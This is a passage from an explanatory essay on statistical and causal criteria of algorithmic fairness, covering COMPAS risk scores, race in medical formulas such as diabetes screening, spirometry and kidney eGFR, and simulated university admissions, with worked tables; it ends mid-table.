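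Some philosophers have asked whether fairness requires either criterion, even with full knowledge of the facts. Brian Hedden, in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), imagines people in two rooms, each holding a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm reads the marks and predicts heads for every coin with a chance above one half. It uses all the relevant information and ignores the rooms, so it is hard to see how it could be unfair to anyone.

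Suppose ten people in room A have coins with a 90 per cent chance of heads and ten have coins with a 10 per cent chance. In room B the chances are 60 and 40 per cent, again for ten people each. On average, half the coins in each room land heads. The algorithm predicts heads when a coin's chance of heads is above 50 per cent, so on average it wrongly predicts heads for 10 per cent of the coins that land tails in room A and 40 per cent in room B. Equalised odds therefore fails even though the base rates are equal. The scores, which are the chances marked on the coins, are calibrated in both rooms. Hedden concludes that, of the statistical criteria he considers, only calibration within groups may be necessary for fairness.

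The example is a convincing argument against equalised odds as a general requirement. It does not settle Kusner and colleagues' argument, because the rooms do not affect the coins. Each person would have received the same prediction in the other room, so the algorithm is also counterfactually fair.

Suppose instead that a guard has filed the coins in room B to make them land heads more often, and that anyone for whom the algorithm predicts heads spends the night in a cell. The scores are still calibrated, but some people in room B go to a cell because of what the guard did. Hedden can reply that the prediction is accurate and that the injustice lies elsewhere, since he distinguishes an unfair algorithm from an unfair society or an unfair use of the algorithm's predictions. That reply would suit an outside forecaster better than a guard who both filed the coins and locks people up. The state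 employs both the police who make the arrests and the judges who use the arrest records, whereas the bank did not turn the qualified woman away from her job. The state therefore has more responsibility than the bank for correcting the data it feeds into its own predictions.

### Long's argument against equal false positive rates

In *Fairness in machine learning*, Long (2020) defends a position close to Hedden's with an example. A teacher marks the essays of two classes by the same standard. In both classes, 80 per cent of the B grades are deserved and the rest should have been As.

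| | Class 1 | Class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Essays that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Essays that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
| Essays given a B | 10 | 20 |
| Of these, deserved an A | 2 | 4 |
| Share of B grades that are wrong | 20% | 20% |
| Share of A essays wrongly given a B | 10% | 40% |

A student in class 2 whose essay deserved an A but got a B cites the last row as evidence that the marking was unfair to class 2. Long answers that the student has no reason to wish they had been in class 1, because the teacher would have given the same essay the same grade there. He argues that if a statistical gap gives nobody a reason to prefer being in the other group, it gives nobody grounds to complain that their group was treated unfairly.

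The argument depends on why good essays in class 2 are so hard to recognise. The same standard applied to both classes, so more of the good essays in class 2 must have looked like B essays. If that happened by chance, Long is right. But suppose an earlier teacher had taught class 2 to hide their best ideas in poorly organised paragraphs. A student in class 2 could then reasonably wish to have been in class 1, where the same ability would have produced an essay that earned an A. The student's complaint is that being in class 2 lowered the grade. Counterfactual fairness tests for that effect, which the figure of 40 per cent does not measure.

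Long's test of preference thus counts against equal false positive rates but can support counterfactual fairness. A Black defendant whose record is longer because of heavier policing has a good reason to wish he had been white. Plečko and Bareinboim estimate that white defendants would have been 14 percentage points more likely to get an adverse prediction had they been non-white, though on the graph of Rho and colleagues it would have made no difference.

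Long also imagines a programme that gives money to people at high risk of rearrest. A false positive would then benefit the person who gets it. Black defendants would still have the higher false positive rate, and equalising the rates would mean requiring a higher score from them to receive the money. In Broward County, the same criterion would favour releasing more Black defendants. Long thinks that direction is plausible only because the group with the higher rearrest rate is also the disadvantaged one.

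In her 2019 law review article *Bias In, Bias Out*, Mayson similarly argues that adjusting algorithms to equalise predictions across racial lines is at best superficial and at worst counterproductive.

Neither Long's argument nor Hedden's vindicates COMPAS. Long points out that judges want to know the risk of reoffending, while COMPAS predicts rearrest. If policing is biased and judges do not allow for it, the score is miscalibrated for their purpose. This is also the best reading of Chiappa and Isaac's objection. Fixing the problem requires a better measure of offending, which equal error rates with respect to arrests would not provide.

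### When injustice makes prediction less accurate

Seth Lazar and Jake Stone argue in *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023) that when a model performs worse for systematically disadvantaged groups, this can be a reason to criticise the model itself, apart from any harm its predictions lead to. In Hedden's example, the algorithm performs worse for room B, but nobody has wronged the people there. In Broward County, heavier policing may be why so many Black defendants who are not rearrested have records associated with high risk. If so, Lazar and Stone's view can explain why the gap in false positive rates is objectionable in Broward County but not in Hedden's example.

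The choice between these views matters most when injustice produced the difference in base rates. Hedden can accept a calibrated score as fair and still criticise the injustice and how courts use the score. Long would have the court check that the score is calibrated to the right outcome and then consider how much harm each mistake does. Lazar and Stone also allow criticism of the score itself, but their view does not imply that the court should equalise false positive rates by setting a different cut-off for each race. Different cut-offs would not help the court distinguish the Black defendants who will reoffend from those who won't. Leaving old drug arrests out of the assessment might help it do so, if police made those arrests mainly because of where people lived.

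Counterfactual fairness would go further and remove from the forecast any effect of race on offending itself. This is harder to defend for violent crime than for loans. Silva answered the objection that the risk is real by saying that institutions could share the cost of loan defaults. A fund can fully compensate a bank, but not the victim of a serious assault. A court that detains people to protect others therefore has a reason to want accurate forecasts of violence in every group, even if discrimination helped cause some of that violence.

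### Where to set the cut-off

The injustice can still affect how high the risk must be before a court detains someone. Long treats this cut-off as a moral judgement about the harm of each kind of mistake. In the simplest version, correct decisions cost nothing, detaining someone needlessly costs c, and releasing someone who then reoffends costs k. Detention does less expected harm than release when the probability p of reoffending satisfies

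(1 − p)c < pk, that is, p > c/(c + k).

The cut-off is 75 per cent if needless detention is three times as bad as a new offence of the kind in question, and 80 per cent if it is four times as bad. Long thinks there are many reasons to believe that detention harms Black defendants and their communities more, which might justify a higher cut-off for them. He adds that once many people in a community are in jail needlessly, each further detention may do more damage. A high false positive rate would then be a reason to raise the cut-off because of its consequences, although it is not itself a measure of unfairness.

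This is a better place to take account of injustice than the score, because it leaves the estimate of danger unchanged and makes the court state how much a defendant's liberty is worth. But a separate cut-off for each race uses race directly in a decision, which the disparate treatment doctrine forbids. A court could avoid this by raising the cut-off for everyone or by considering what detention would do to the particular defendant, such as the loss of a job or a home. Long doubts that most pretrial detention is justified. If he is right, a fairer score would mainly make an unjustified practice more orderly.

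The practical effect of any of this depends on how judges use the scores. Zilka and colleagues reported in 2023 that risk tools were common at pretrial hearings and sentencing in most American states. They also cite Stevenson and Doleac's study of judges in Virginia. Adopting a tool there changed neither the incarceration rate nor the crime rate, and there was no evidence that it changed racial disparities in sentencing. It is not known how much attention the judges paid to the tool's recommendations.

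## Medical risk scores: when accurate prediction helps the patient

Courts use high risk scores to justify detention, but doctors use them to decide which patients to offer a test or a medicine. The argument for leaving the effects of injustice out of a prediction is weakest in medicine, at least when the illness is reliably diagnosed.

Suppose two groups of 100 people each live in the same city. In group 1, damp housing and polluted air make 30 people ill. Group 0 lives in better conditions, and 20 people become ill. Even if doctors diagnose every case correctly, the argument of Loftus and colleagues still applies, because group membership affects illness through unjust living conditions. Averaging out that effect would give both groups a target rate of 25 per cent.

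A clinic has 50 places in a treatment programme, enough for everyone who is ill. If it follows accurate predictions, 30 places go to group 1 and 20 to group 0. If it follows the adjusted target, each group gets 25. Even if the clinic ranks people perfectly within each group, five ill people in group 1 go without treatment while five healthy people in group 0 receive it. Adjusting both groups to 20 per cent, the rate group 1 would have had in better housing, does not help, because the groups' scores are still equal and each group still gets 25 places.

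In the loan example, the same adjustment helped the group that employers had mistreated, because a lower predicted risk got people a loan, but here it keeps patients out of the programme.

### Dropping race and removing its effect

Most of the medical debate concerns a smaller change, removing race as an input. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes a growing number of American specialties and institutions that have moved away from formulas that use race. Deleting race from a formula does not remove its effects on the other inputs, such as weight or blood pressure, so Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, distinguish between deleting the input and removing those effects.

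Suppose the bad living conditions also give 75 people in group 1 high blood pressure, compared with 25 in group 0. The table shows three possible risk scores, in per cent.

| Score | Group 0, normal pressure | Group 0, high pressure | Group 1, normal pressure | Group 1, high pressure | Average, group 0 | Average, group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 17 | 29 | 21 | 33 | 20 | 30 |
| Group deleted from the formula | 18 | 32 | 18 | 32 | 21.5 | 28.5 |
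| Whole effect of group removed | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Removing group membership from the model's inputs narrows the gap between the groups' average scores from ten points to seven, because blood pressure still reflects much of the difference in risk. The simplest way to remove the whole effect of group membership is to drop blood pressure too, since group membership influences it, but that leaves the model with no inputs.

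If treatment is worthwhile above a risk of 30 per cent, the accurate score selects the 75 people in group 1 with high blood pressure. Leaving group membership out of the score adds 25 people from group 0, for whom treatment does slightly more harm than good. Removing the whole effect of group membership leaves everyone untreated. So a formula that works well without race as an input isn't evidence that medicine could do without race's effects on the other inputs.

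### Diabetes screening without race

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2018) uses diabetes screening to argue against several fairness criteria. The data come from an American health survey of about 15,000 adults that includes laboratory tests, so its record of diabetes depends less on who gets to see a doctor. About 11 per cent of Asian Americans and 9 per cent of white Americans have the disease. A blood test takes time and money, and is worth having if a person's risk exceeds roughly 1.5 per cent.

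When the risk estimate uses age, body mass index and race, 81 per cent of Asian Americans and 69 per cent of white Americans are above that cut-off. To satisfy demographic parity by screening 75 per cent of each group, doctors would have to raise the cut-off to 2.2 per cent for Asian patients and lower it to 1 per cent for white patients. Some Asian patients would then miss a test they need, and some white patients would take one they do not need, with no benefit to either group.

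Equalised odds has the same defect. A single cut-off for everybody violates it, because doctors then test 79 per cent of healthy Asian Americans and 67 per cent of healthy white Americans. In a similar analysis, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found that the test would miss 1.7 per cent of white patients with diabetes and under 0.1 per cent of Asian patients with diabetes. Making both figures 0.7 per cent would take cut-offs of 0.9 per cent for white patients and 2.5 per cent for Asian patients, which would again harm people in both groups. Calibration by race is therefore the criterion to keep here.

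A diabetes risk formula that leaves out race is miscalibrated, because it underestimates risk for Asian patients and overestimates it for white patients. With a cut-off of 1.5 per cent, white patients are tested once their actual risk reaches 1 per cent, but Asian patients only once theirs reaches 3 per cent. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues describe a 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5. The patient's estimated risk is 1.15 per cent, too low for a test to be recommended, but about 2 per cent of Asian patients with this score have diabetes. Nearly 14 per cent of Asian patients would miss a worthwhile test in this way, and about 9 per cent of white patients would have a test that is not worthwhile for them.

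How much does that matter? Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023), in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, count the cost of a test as 1 and the benefit of detecting diabetes as 70. A person with risk p then gains, on average,

70p − 1

from a test. The gain is zero at a risk of about 1.4 per cent, and 0.4 at a risk of 2 per cent. If a test costs $100, including the patient's time, the 30-year-old loses the equivalent of $40 by not having one. Averaged over everyone, including race in the formula is worth only about $1.50 a person. It is worth almost $8 to Asian Americans, $1.60 to white Americans and a few cents to Black and Hispanic Americans. The amounts are small because most people get the same advice either way, from 84 per cent of Asian patients to 97 per cent of Black patients, and the others have risks near the cut-off, where a test makes little difference.

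An average loss of $8 can include serious losses for a few patients. If about 140 of every 1,000 Asian patients miss a test and the total loss is 77 units, roughly three of the 140 have undetected diabetes.

In *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025) extended the analysis to heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. They averaged race out of established formulas and compared the resulting scores with the originals. The scores without race underestimated Black patients' risk of heart disease and lung cancer, and overestimated Asian patients' risk of breast and lung cancer. Still, at least 95 per cent of people would get the same recommendation from either score. If the benefit of treating one patient who needs it counts as 1 unit, the heart disease formula without race provided 388 units per 10,000 people, and including race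 added 2.

Rationing changes this result. If only the quarter of people at highest risk could have statins, which lower cholesterol, including race would increase the benefit to Black patients by about 80 units per 10,000, from 533. The people whose treatment depends on which formula is used would then be well above the risk at which statins start to be worthwhile. All these figures assume the original formulas are accurate. If the differences between groups came partly from biased diagnoses, including race could make the predictions worse.

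Larger data sets also show a disadvantage for Asian patients. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) reports on a formula for predicting diabetes in 477,558 patients. When the formula left out ethnicity, it underestimated the risk for Asian and Black patients, and Asian patients benefited less from its use. Screening a random 5 per cent of patients narrowed the gap in benefit between Asian and white patients, but only by subjecting more healthy people in both groups to intervention.

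None of this shows that injustice causes the difference in diabetes rates. Corbett-Davies and colleagues think the difference reflects both environmental and genetic factors, and they warn against reading it as an effect of race. But a patient with a 2 per cent risk benefits from a test whatever the source of the risk, so a doctor has no reason to subtract any part of the risk that injustice caused.

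### Lung function: using race to remove its effect

Lung tests show how different the two changes can be. A patient blows into a machine, and the doctor compares the volume of air with what a healthy person of the same age, sex and height would manage. Until recently, the standard comparison also took race into account. Suppose a Black patient blows out 3.2 litres, and the expected volume is 4 litres for people in general and 3.5 litres for Black people. The patient looks healthier by the race-specific comparison, reaching 91 per cent of the expected volume rather than 80 per cent.

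The race-specific equation removes the group difference even though race is an input, as the residuals for law students do. *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms* describes childhood pollution and poor nutrition as more plausible explanations of the difference than innate factors. If that is right, the race-specific equation treats the damage from pollution and poor nutrition as normal for Black patients. A race-neutral equation omits race, so the damage remains visible in the results.

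The American Thoracic Society recommended the race-neutral equations in April 2023. In *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation*, a study of 8,431 people, the equations raised the share of Black patients classed as having restricted lungs from 26.8 to 37.5 per cent and lowered the share of white patients from 22.6 to 18 per cent.

Whether the additional diagnoses are correct depends on how low lung function affects health. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* cites evidence that low lung function has similar implications for mortality in different racial groups, and that adjusting for race does not improve the prediction of clinical events. *Race-Specific Spirometry Equations Do Not Improve Models of Dyspnea* found that adjusting for race also did not improve the prediction of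 breathlessness or of lung features visible on scans in two groups of smokers.

*Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations* objects that models of lung volume fit the data less well without race, and suggests that the race-neutral equations may label healthy Black people as ill. Race does help to predict lung volume, but that doesn't show that a low volume is harmless. Breathlessness and survival are better tests of harm, and so far they favour the race-neutral equations, though some of the new diagnoses may still be wrong.

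### Kidney function and the transplant list

Doctors usually use the level of creatinine, a waste product, in the blood to estimate how well the kidneys are filtering. In earlier studies, Black participants had higher creatinine levels on average than other participants with the same measured kidney function, so an equation published in 2009 multiplied the estimate for Black patients by 1.159. The equation used race to interpret creatinine levels, much as the insurer in the red car example needed race to interpret a car's colour.

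The multiplier affected access to kidney transplants. In the United States, an estimate of 20 or below lets a patient start to accumulate waiting time for a kidney. A Black patient whose estimate was 18 without the multiplier had an estimate of 20.9 with it, and so could not start accumulating time until the disease got worse.

In 2021 the equation's developers published versions without race and tested them on 4,050 people with directly measured kidney function. The table gives the median error, in millilitres of blood filtered per minute for a standard body size.

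| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| Creatinine, multiplier deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| Creatinine, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |
| Creatinine and cystatin C, refitted without race | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high |

With creatinine alone, dropping race more than doubled the difference in error between Black patients and others. *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* therefore objects that the same race-free estimate corresponds to different kidney function in the two groups. This is correct about calibration, but adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, returned the difference to about its original size. The direction of the errors varies across other studies. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*,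 a review of six studies, found that some equations overestimated Black people's kidney function and others underestimated it. The developers' test also provides little evidence about patients near the transplant threshold, because only 14 of its 579 Black participants had kidney function below 30.

The national transplant network banned formulas that include race in July 2022. From January 2023, according to the transplant registry SRTR, it backdated the waiting time of Black candidates if their records showed that the old formula had delayed them. A study of 181,314 candidates by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues, published in March 2026 and reported by HealthDay, found that more than 21,000 candidates gained waiting time, a median of 1.7 years. Black candidates received about 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings than expected without the change. Missing records limited the benefit. *A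 Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that 109 of 274 eligible Black patients at one hospital gained waiting time, while 104 lacked the necessary laboratory results.

More transplants for Black candidates do not show that the new equations are more accurate. Donated kidneys are scarce, so moving one patient up the list moves others down. The policy is justified if the old multiplier made Black patients wait longer than equally sick patients of other races. The first row of the table gives some support for this, but its data come mostly from people with much healthier kidneys than transplant candidates have.

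### Measuring the causes directly

In Undark's *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), a doctor describes having to enter a patient's race as "Black, White, or other" to calculate the risk of heart disease. These crude categories are inadequate proxies for genetic variation, according to *Teaching Internal Medicine Residents to Critically Appraise the Role of Race*, and equally poor proxies for structural racism, according to *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias*. If damp housing causes an illness and Black patients are more likely to live in it, a formula that uses race instead of housing conditions overstates the risk for a Black patient in a dry house and understates it for a white patient in a damp one.

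Another objection is that adding risk for being Black can suggest that Black people are naturally less healthy, when the cause may be housing that a city could repair. Coots and colleagues concluded in 2023 that if using race reduces trust in medicine, the modest clinical benefit may not justify it. That is reasonable for a routine blood test, where using race changes few decisions, but much less convincing when treatment is scarce or for the few patients whose disease goes undetected.

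One way to avoid the choice is to measure the causes of illness that race stands in for. As with loans, an accurate formula can leave out race and stay calibrated if its other inputs contain all the information that race gives about the outcome. In the invented city, recording damp and air pollution might be enough.

This is harder with real data. Coots and colleagues added waist size, family history of diabetes, depression, income, health insurance and food security, among other factors, to their diabetes formula, but it remained miscalibrated by race. The survey's measures may have been too rough, or important causes may have been missing. The American Heart Association took a similar approach with its PREVENT equations for heart disease, which leave out race. Coots and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that formulas newly trained with better inputs might be less miscalibrated than the ones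 they made by averaging race out.

Measuring the causes of illness directly would satisfy many critics of the use of race in medicine, but doing so is nearly the opposite of predicting the "fair components" of illness. Injustice made group 1 ill through damp housing, so the scores from a formula that includes damp housing reflect the full effect of that injustice. A patient in group 1 would have had a lower score if they had been in group 0. The formula therefore fails counterfactual fairness, but the clinic should still use it.

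### Can the argument be limited to burdens?

A defender of the argument could accept all this and restrict the argument to predictions used to impose burdens, such as detention or the refusal of a loan. One difficulty is that the restriction would have to apply to each use of a score separately, because the same score can help someone in one use and harm them in another. A diagnosis of poor lung function can entitle someone to disability benefits, but it can also keep them out of the fire service or raise their insurance premiums. A low estimate of kidney function speeds up a transplant but rules out some medicines.

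Some predictions used to impose burdens, such as detention, also do less harm when they include the effect of the protected attribute. COMPAS does not take sex into account. Corbett-Davies and colleagues show that in Broward County about 55 per cent of women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with 65 per cent of men. Women with a score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five. A judge who treats women and men with the same score alike therefore holds women to a stricter standard, and a score that accounted for this difference would spare some women detention.

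A more promising distinction depends on whose interests accuracy serves. Corbett-Davies and colleagues cite Paulus and Kent's contrast between "polar" settings, where the parties have competing interests, and "non-polar" ones, where their interests broadly agree. Diabetes screening is non-polar because an error in either direction makes the patient worse off, and a different score could not shift the burden of past injustice to someone else. Lending is polar because an applicant may gain from a score that understates the risk while the bank loses. Someone has to bear the burden of the injustice, and arguably it should not be the applicant.

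But the clinic with 50 places is polar too, because patients compete for treatment, and removing the effect of bad housing took places from the people that bad housing had made ill. Whether the adjustment is justified therefore depends on the direction of the harm as well as on whether interests compete.

A narrower version of the argument still holds. People already harmed by an injustice should not also lose a loan, their liberty or medical care because of that harm. This principle counts against using an accurate score for loan default risk without adjustment for the woman whom a prejudiced employer turned away, but it counts in favour of using an accurate score for the patients in damp housing. Applying it requires knowing how a decision would affect the person, which often requires an accurate forecast, as in the case where a loan might have left a borrower worse off.

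A modeller could express the principle in terms of fair and unfair paths by permitting the path through housing in a clinic's score and forbidding it in a lender's. But the housing is equally unjust in both cases, so whether the path is acceptable depends on how the score is used. Loftus and colleagues' rule against reproducing an outcome affected by A applies regardless of that use.

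## Simulated university admissions: what the causal alternatives cost

A rule against reproducing biased outcomes may do some good but more harm. One can check by comparing the decisions it allows with those it rules out. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) made this comparison for a simulated university. They proved that a university following any of several causal definitions of fairness will almost always do worse on both graduation and diversity than it could have done otherwise.

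### The applicants and the definitions

The simulation has 100,000 applicants, about a third of them from a disadvantaged racial group. In the causal graph, race affects educational opportunities, which affect both a student's preparation for college and their score on an admissions test. Preparation also affects the test score, and preparation and admission together affect the chance of graduating. The university sees only race and test scores, and it can admit half of the applicants. The value of admitting someone is

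u = chance of graduating if admitted + λ (for members of the disadvantaged group only).

The simulation sets λ = 1/4, so four additional students from the disadvantaged group count as much as one additional graduate. People who care more about diversity would choose a higher λ.

Nilforoshan and colleagues tested counterfactual fairness and a path-specific version that forbids only the effect of race on admission through opportunities and test scores. They also tested three definitions that compare groups by what admission would lead to:

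- *Counterfactual equalised odds.* Among applicants who would graduate if admitted, the university admits the same share of each group, and likewise among those who would not.
- *Principal fairness.* The university admits the same share of each group among applicants who are alike both in whether they would graduate if admitted and in whether they would graduate if rejected, since they might go to college elsewhere.
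- *Counterfactual predictive parity.* Among rejected applicants, the same share of each group would have graduated if admitted.

For each definition, they computed the policy that maximised u. In every case, another policy produced both more graduates and more students from the disadvantaged group.

An invented college with 380 places and 2,200 applicants shows how this happens. Strong applicants have a 75 per cent chance of graduating and weak ones a 25 per cent chance. Group 0 has 660 strong and 660 weak applicants, and group 1 has 220 strong and 660 weak.

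| Policy | Group 0, strong | Group 0, weak | Group 1, strong | Group 1, weak | Graduates | Students from group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 114 | 114 | 38 | 114 | 171 | 152 |
| Counterfactual equalised odds | 240 | 0 | 110 | 30 | 270 | 140 |
| Strong applicants only | 200 | 0 | 180 | 0 | 285 | 180 |

Under the policy in the middle row, the college admits 27 per cent of potential graduates and 9 per cent of potential dropouts in each group. No other policy that satisfies counterfactual equalised odds produces more graduates. Yet the college rejects 110 strong applicants from group 1 and admits 30 weak ones from the same group.

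The college has to admit weak applicants from group 1 because the groups' graduation rates differ. If it admitted only strong applicants, it would take three potential graduates for every potential dropout from each group. But group 0 has as many potential graduates as potential dropouts, while group 1 has only three potential graduates for every five potential dropouts. To admit the same share of potential graduates from each group, and the same share of potential dropouts, the college must lower the ratio among its group 1 students from 3 to 1.8, which it can do only by admitting weak applicants. Replacing them with strong applicants from group 1 would produce more graduates without reducing diversity.

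The general proof uses the same idea. An efficient university admits the best applicants within each group, so with two groups it has only two cut-offs to choose. The number of places and the requirement for potential graduates fix both, so the requirement for potential dropouts holds only by coincidence. "Almost always" here means that such a coincidence would have probability zero if the mix of applicants were chosen at random.

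This argument does not depend on counterfactuals, and Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a similar result for ordinary equalised odds. Their theorem is therefore no reason to return to equalised odds. Counterfactual predictive parity is less demanding, and an efficient policy can sometimes satisfy it. They rule this out for one common situation, in which the disadvantaged group has the lower average chance of graduating and the chances in both groups follow bell-like beta distributions. A university does, however, need a calibrated forecast of graduation to find the efficient policies.

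### Why counterfactual fairness can require a lottery

In the simulation, the best policy under both counterfactual fairness and its path-specific version was a lottery that gave every applicant the same chance of admission, whatever their test score. The exam example from the beginning shows why. Members of group 1 get one extra point, a hidden variable U is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and students pass with at least 2 points. Suppose a university knows only each applicant's group and whether they passed. Let p₀ and f₀ be the admission chances of those who passed and failed in group 0, and p₁ and f₁ the chances in group 1.

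1. Someone who passed in group 0 has U = 2 and would also have passed in group 1, so p₀ = p₁.
2. Someone who failed in group 1 has U = 0 and would also have failed in group 0, so f₁ = f₀.
3. Someone who failed in group 0 has U = 0 or U = 1, and would have failed or passed in group 1 with equal probability, so f₀ = (p₁ + f₁)/2.

Replacing f₁ with f₀ in the last equation gives f₀ = p₁, so all four chances are equal.

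When many scores are possible, the proof starts with the applicants who have the highest chance of admission. Had they belonged to the other group, their average chance would have to be the same. Since nobody has a higher chance, every score they might have had in that group must carry this same chance. Repeating the argument extends the result to everyone. If the university also recorded age, and race did not affect age, it could select by age but still not by test score.

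The proof requires that some students with the same score would have had different scores from one another in the other group. Nilforoshan and colleagues give the example of three majority students who all scored 95 and who, with a minority student's opportunities, would have scored 80, 85 and 90. If race changed everyone's score by the same number of points, c, a university could set the two groups' cut-offs c points apart and satisfy counterfactual fairness without a lottery. The law school residuals rely on this assumption of a constant effect. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect constant effects to be rare, and the unequal residuals that Rosenblatt and Witter found are evidence against a constant effect in the law school data.

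Kusner and colleagues' other method, which estimates a hidden variable, avoids the lottery because it satisfies the definition only approximately. In the exam example, a student who passed in group 0 would also have passed in group 1, but with an estimated U of 1.5 instead of 2.

### Can a university separate predictions from decisions?

Nilforoshan and colleagues would rather have a university state how much it values graduation and diversity, then choose the policy that best achieves both. They concede that this is hard in practice because the university has to estimate the effects of its decisions and find out what people want.

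The theorem covers people who rank applicants within each group the same way and disagree only about how much weight to give diversity. Someone who thinks applicants have a right to a decision unaffected by their race, whatever the results, may still prefer the lottery. The theorem also assumes that applicants' value to the university varies smoothly, without large clusters of equally good candidates.

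The better policies may also be illegal, because they can use a different cut-off for each race. Corbett-Davies and colleagues, who include everyone who ran the simulation, note that in 2023 the US Supreme Court barred colleges from explicitly considering race in admissions. Colleges may still consider what applicants write about how race affected their lives, and may seek economic, geographic or other kinds of diversity.

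Silva objects that counterfactual fairness constrains only predictions, so decisions can still serve other aims. A university could predict first-year grades fairly and then allocate places by a fixed rule that guarantees a minimum intake from some backgrounds. In his view, anyone who expects the definition to guarantee efficient decisions has "seriously misunderstood it". Nilforoshan and colleagues acknowledge that the literature on causal fairness is sometimes unclear about whether it means predictions or decisions, and Silva admits that the abstract of the original paper used the two terms interchangeably.

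This reply works when race shifts all scores equally. Ranking applicants by their residuals then gives the same order within each group as ranking by their scores, so a university that also chooses how many applicants to admit from each group can reach any efficient policy. The final decisions would no longer be counterfactually fair, which Silva accepts.

The reply does not help with the lottery. In the exam example, p₀, f₀, p₁ and f₁ could also stand for predicted grades, and the same equations would make all four predictions equal. A prediction based on U itself would avoid this, but no admissions office can observe U.

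### Three ways to get misleading data

A different reply is that the accuracy lost by making a prediction fair may not be a real loss. Researchers often measure it against recorded outcomes, and those data may be misleading. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, examine three ways data can be misleading and match counterfactual fairness with a different statistical criterion for each. Let W be the features that the protected attribute A does not affect, Y* the recorded outcome, and S whether a person is in the data.

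measurement error: W → Y → Y* ← A

selection on the label: W → Y → S ← A

selection on the predictors: Y ← W → S ← A

A does not affect the true outcome Y in any of these graphs, yet A is associated with the outcome in the data.

Measurement error is the measurement bias described earlier, in which A affects only the record. W is independent of A, so a prediction based on W satisfies demographic parity.

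In the other two graphs, the association comes from who is in the data. Suppose a hospital has laboratory results mostly for people who are ill or rich. Healthy people in its data are then more likely to be rich, even if wealth and health are unrelated in the population. This is selection on the label, because the outcome (illness) affects who is included. Among people with the same outcome, W is independent of A, so a fair prediction satisfies equalised odds.

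Selection on the predictors occurs, for instance, when a bank has records only of its own customers, who chose it partly because of their finances and their group. Finances also affect repayment. Among people with the same finances, group membership does not help predict repayment, so a fair prediction is calibrated.

In the hospital example, each group has 100 patients, half of them frail. Sixty per cent of frail patients and 20 per cent of the others need extra care, and the hospital flags the frail patients. Group 0's data are complete. The table shows what an auditor would calculate for group 1 under each problem.

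| Data on group 1 | Share flagged | True positive rate | False positive rate | In need among the flagged | In need among the unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, as for group 0 | 50% | 75% | 33% | 60% | 20% |
| One case of need in five unrecorded | 50% | 75% | 38% | 48% | 16% |
| Half of those not in need missing | 57% | 75% | 33% | 75% | 33% |
| Half of those not frail missing | 67% | 86% | 50% | 60% | 20% |

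The flag satisfies all three criteria in the full population, so every discrepancy in the table comes from the data. If half of the people not in need are missing, an auditor who insisted on calibration would make the hospital score frail patients in group 1 at 75 per cent, although only 60 per cent of them need care. If half of those who are not frail are missing, an auditor who insisted on equalised odds would wrongly fault the flag.

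Either equalised odds or calibration can therefore be the right test even when base rates differ in the data. This is compatible with Loftus and colleagues' argument, which applies only when A affects Y. Unlike the impossibility theorems, it also gives a reason to choose one criterion over the other.

Anthis and Veitch state that a prediction is counterfactually fair if and only if it satisfies the matching criterion. They suggest that developers could therefore use existing tools for, say, demographic parity to achieve counterfactual fairness. This is risky because the step from the criterion back to counterfactual fairness assumes that no effects of A cancel out exactly, and a program that adjusts a prediction until it satisfies demographic parity may produce such a cancellation. Silva's standardised scores, for example, are independent of A, but a particular person's score might have been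 different in the other group. Silva names Anthis and Veitch's paper among those that readers should check for missing assumptions.

Such results are more safely used to detect unfairness. Bhadane and colleagues prove that, in the Berkeley graph without hidden common causes, counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity. A clear failure of demographic parity is then evidence that the admissions were not counterfactually fair, but equal admission rates would not show that they were.

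### Accuracy in an unbiased population

Anthis and Veitch also prove that the most accurate counterfactually fair prediction in selected data can be the most accurate of all predictions in the full population. If selection depends on the predictors, this requires no further condition on the outcome. In the hospital example, 60 per cent of the frail patients in each group in the data need care, as in the population.

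If selection depends on the label, the outcome must also be as common in the data as in the population. The hospital example does not meet this condition because half of group 1's healthy patients are missing. This raises the share of patients who need care from 40 per cent in the population to 47 per cent in the data, and a fair score would overstate the risk for frail patients as 67 per cent.

They offer no such theorem for measurement error. When a fifth of group 1's cases are unrecorded, a fair score understates everyone's need, as does the score of a model that cannot distinguish the groups.

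To test the theory, Anthis and Veitch took a standard dataset for predicting high incomes and added an artificial protected attribute that affected only each person's recorded race. They then introduced each kind of bias and trained an ordinary model on the biased data. Their fair model averages the ordinary model's predictions over the groups, weighted by group size, as the discrimination-free insurance price does. These averaged predictions are counterfactually fair here because, unlike engine power in the insurance example, the features that A affects add no information about the outcome once W and A are known.

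The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

| Bias | Ordinary model, biased data | Fair model, biased data | Ordinary model, unbiased data | Fair model, unbiased data | Model trained on unbiased data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 82.8 | 77.0 | 80.3 | 82.0 | 86.7 |
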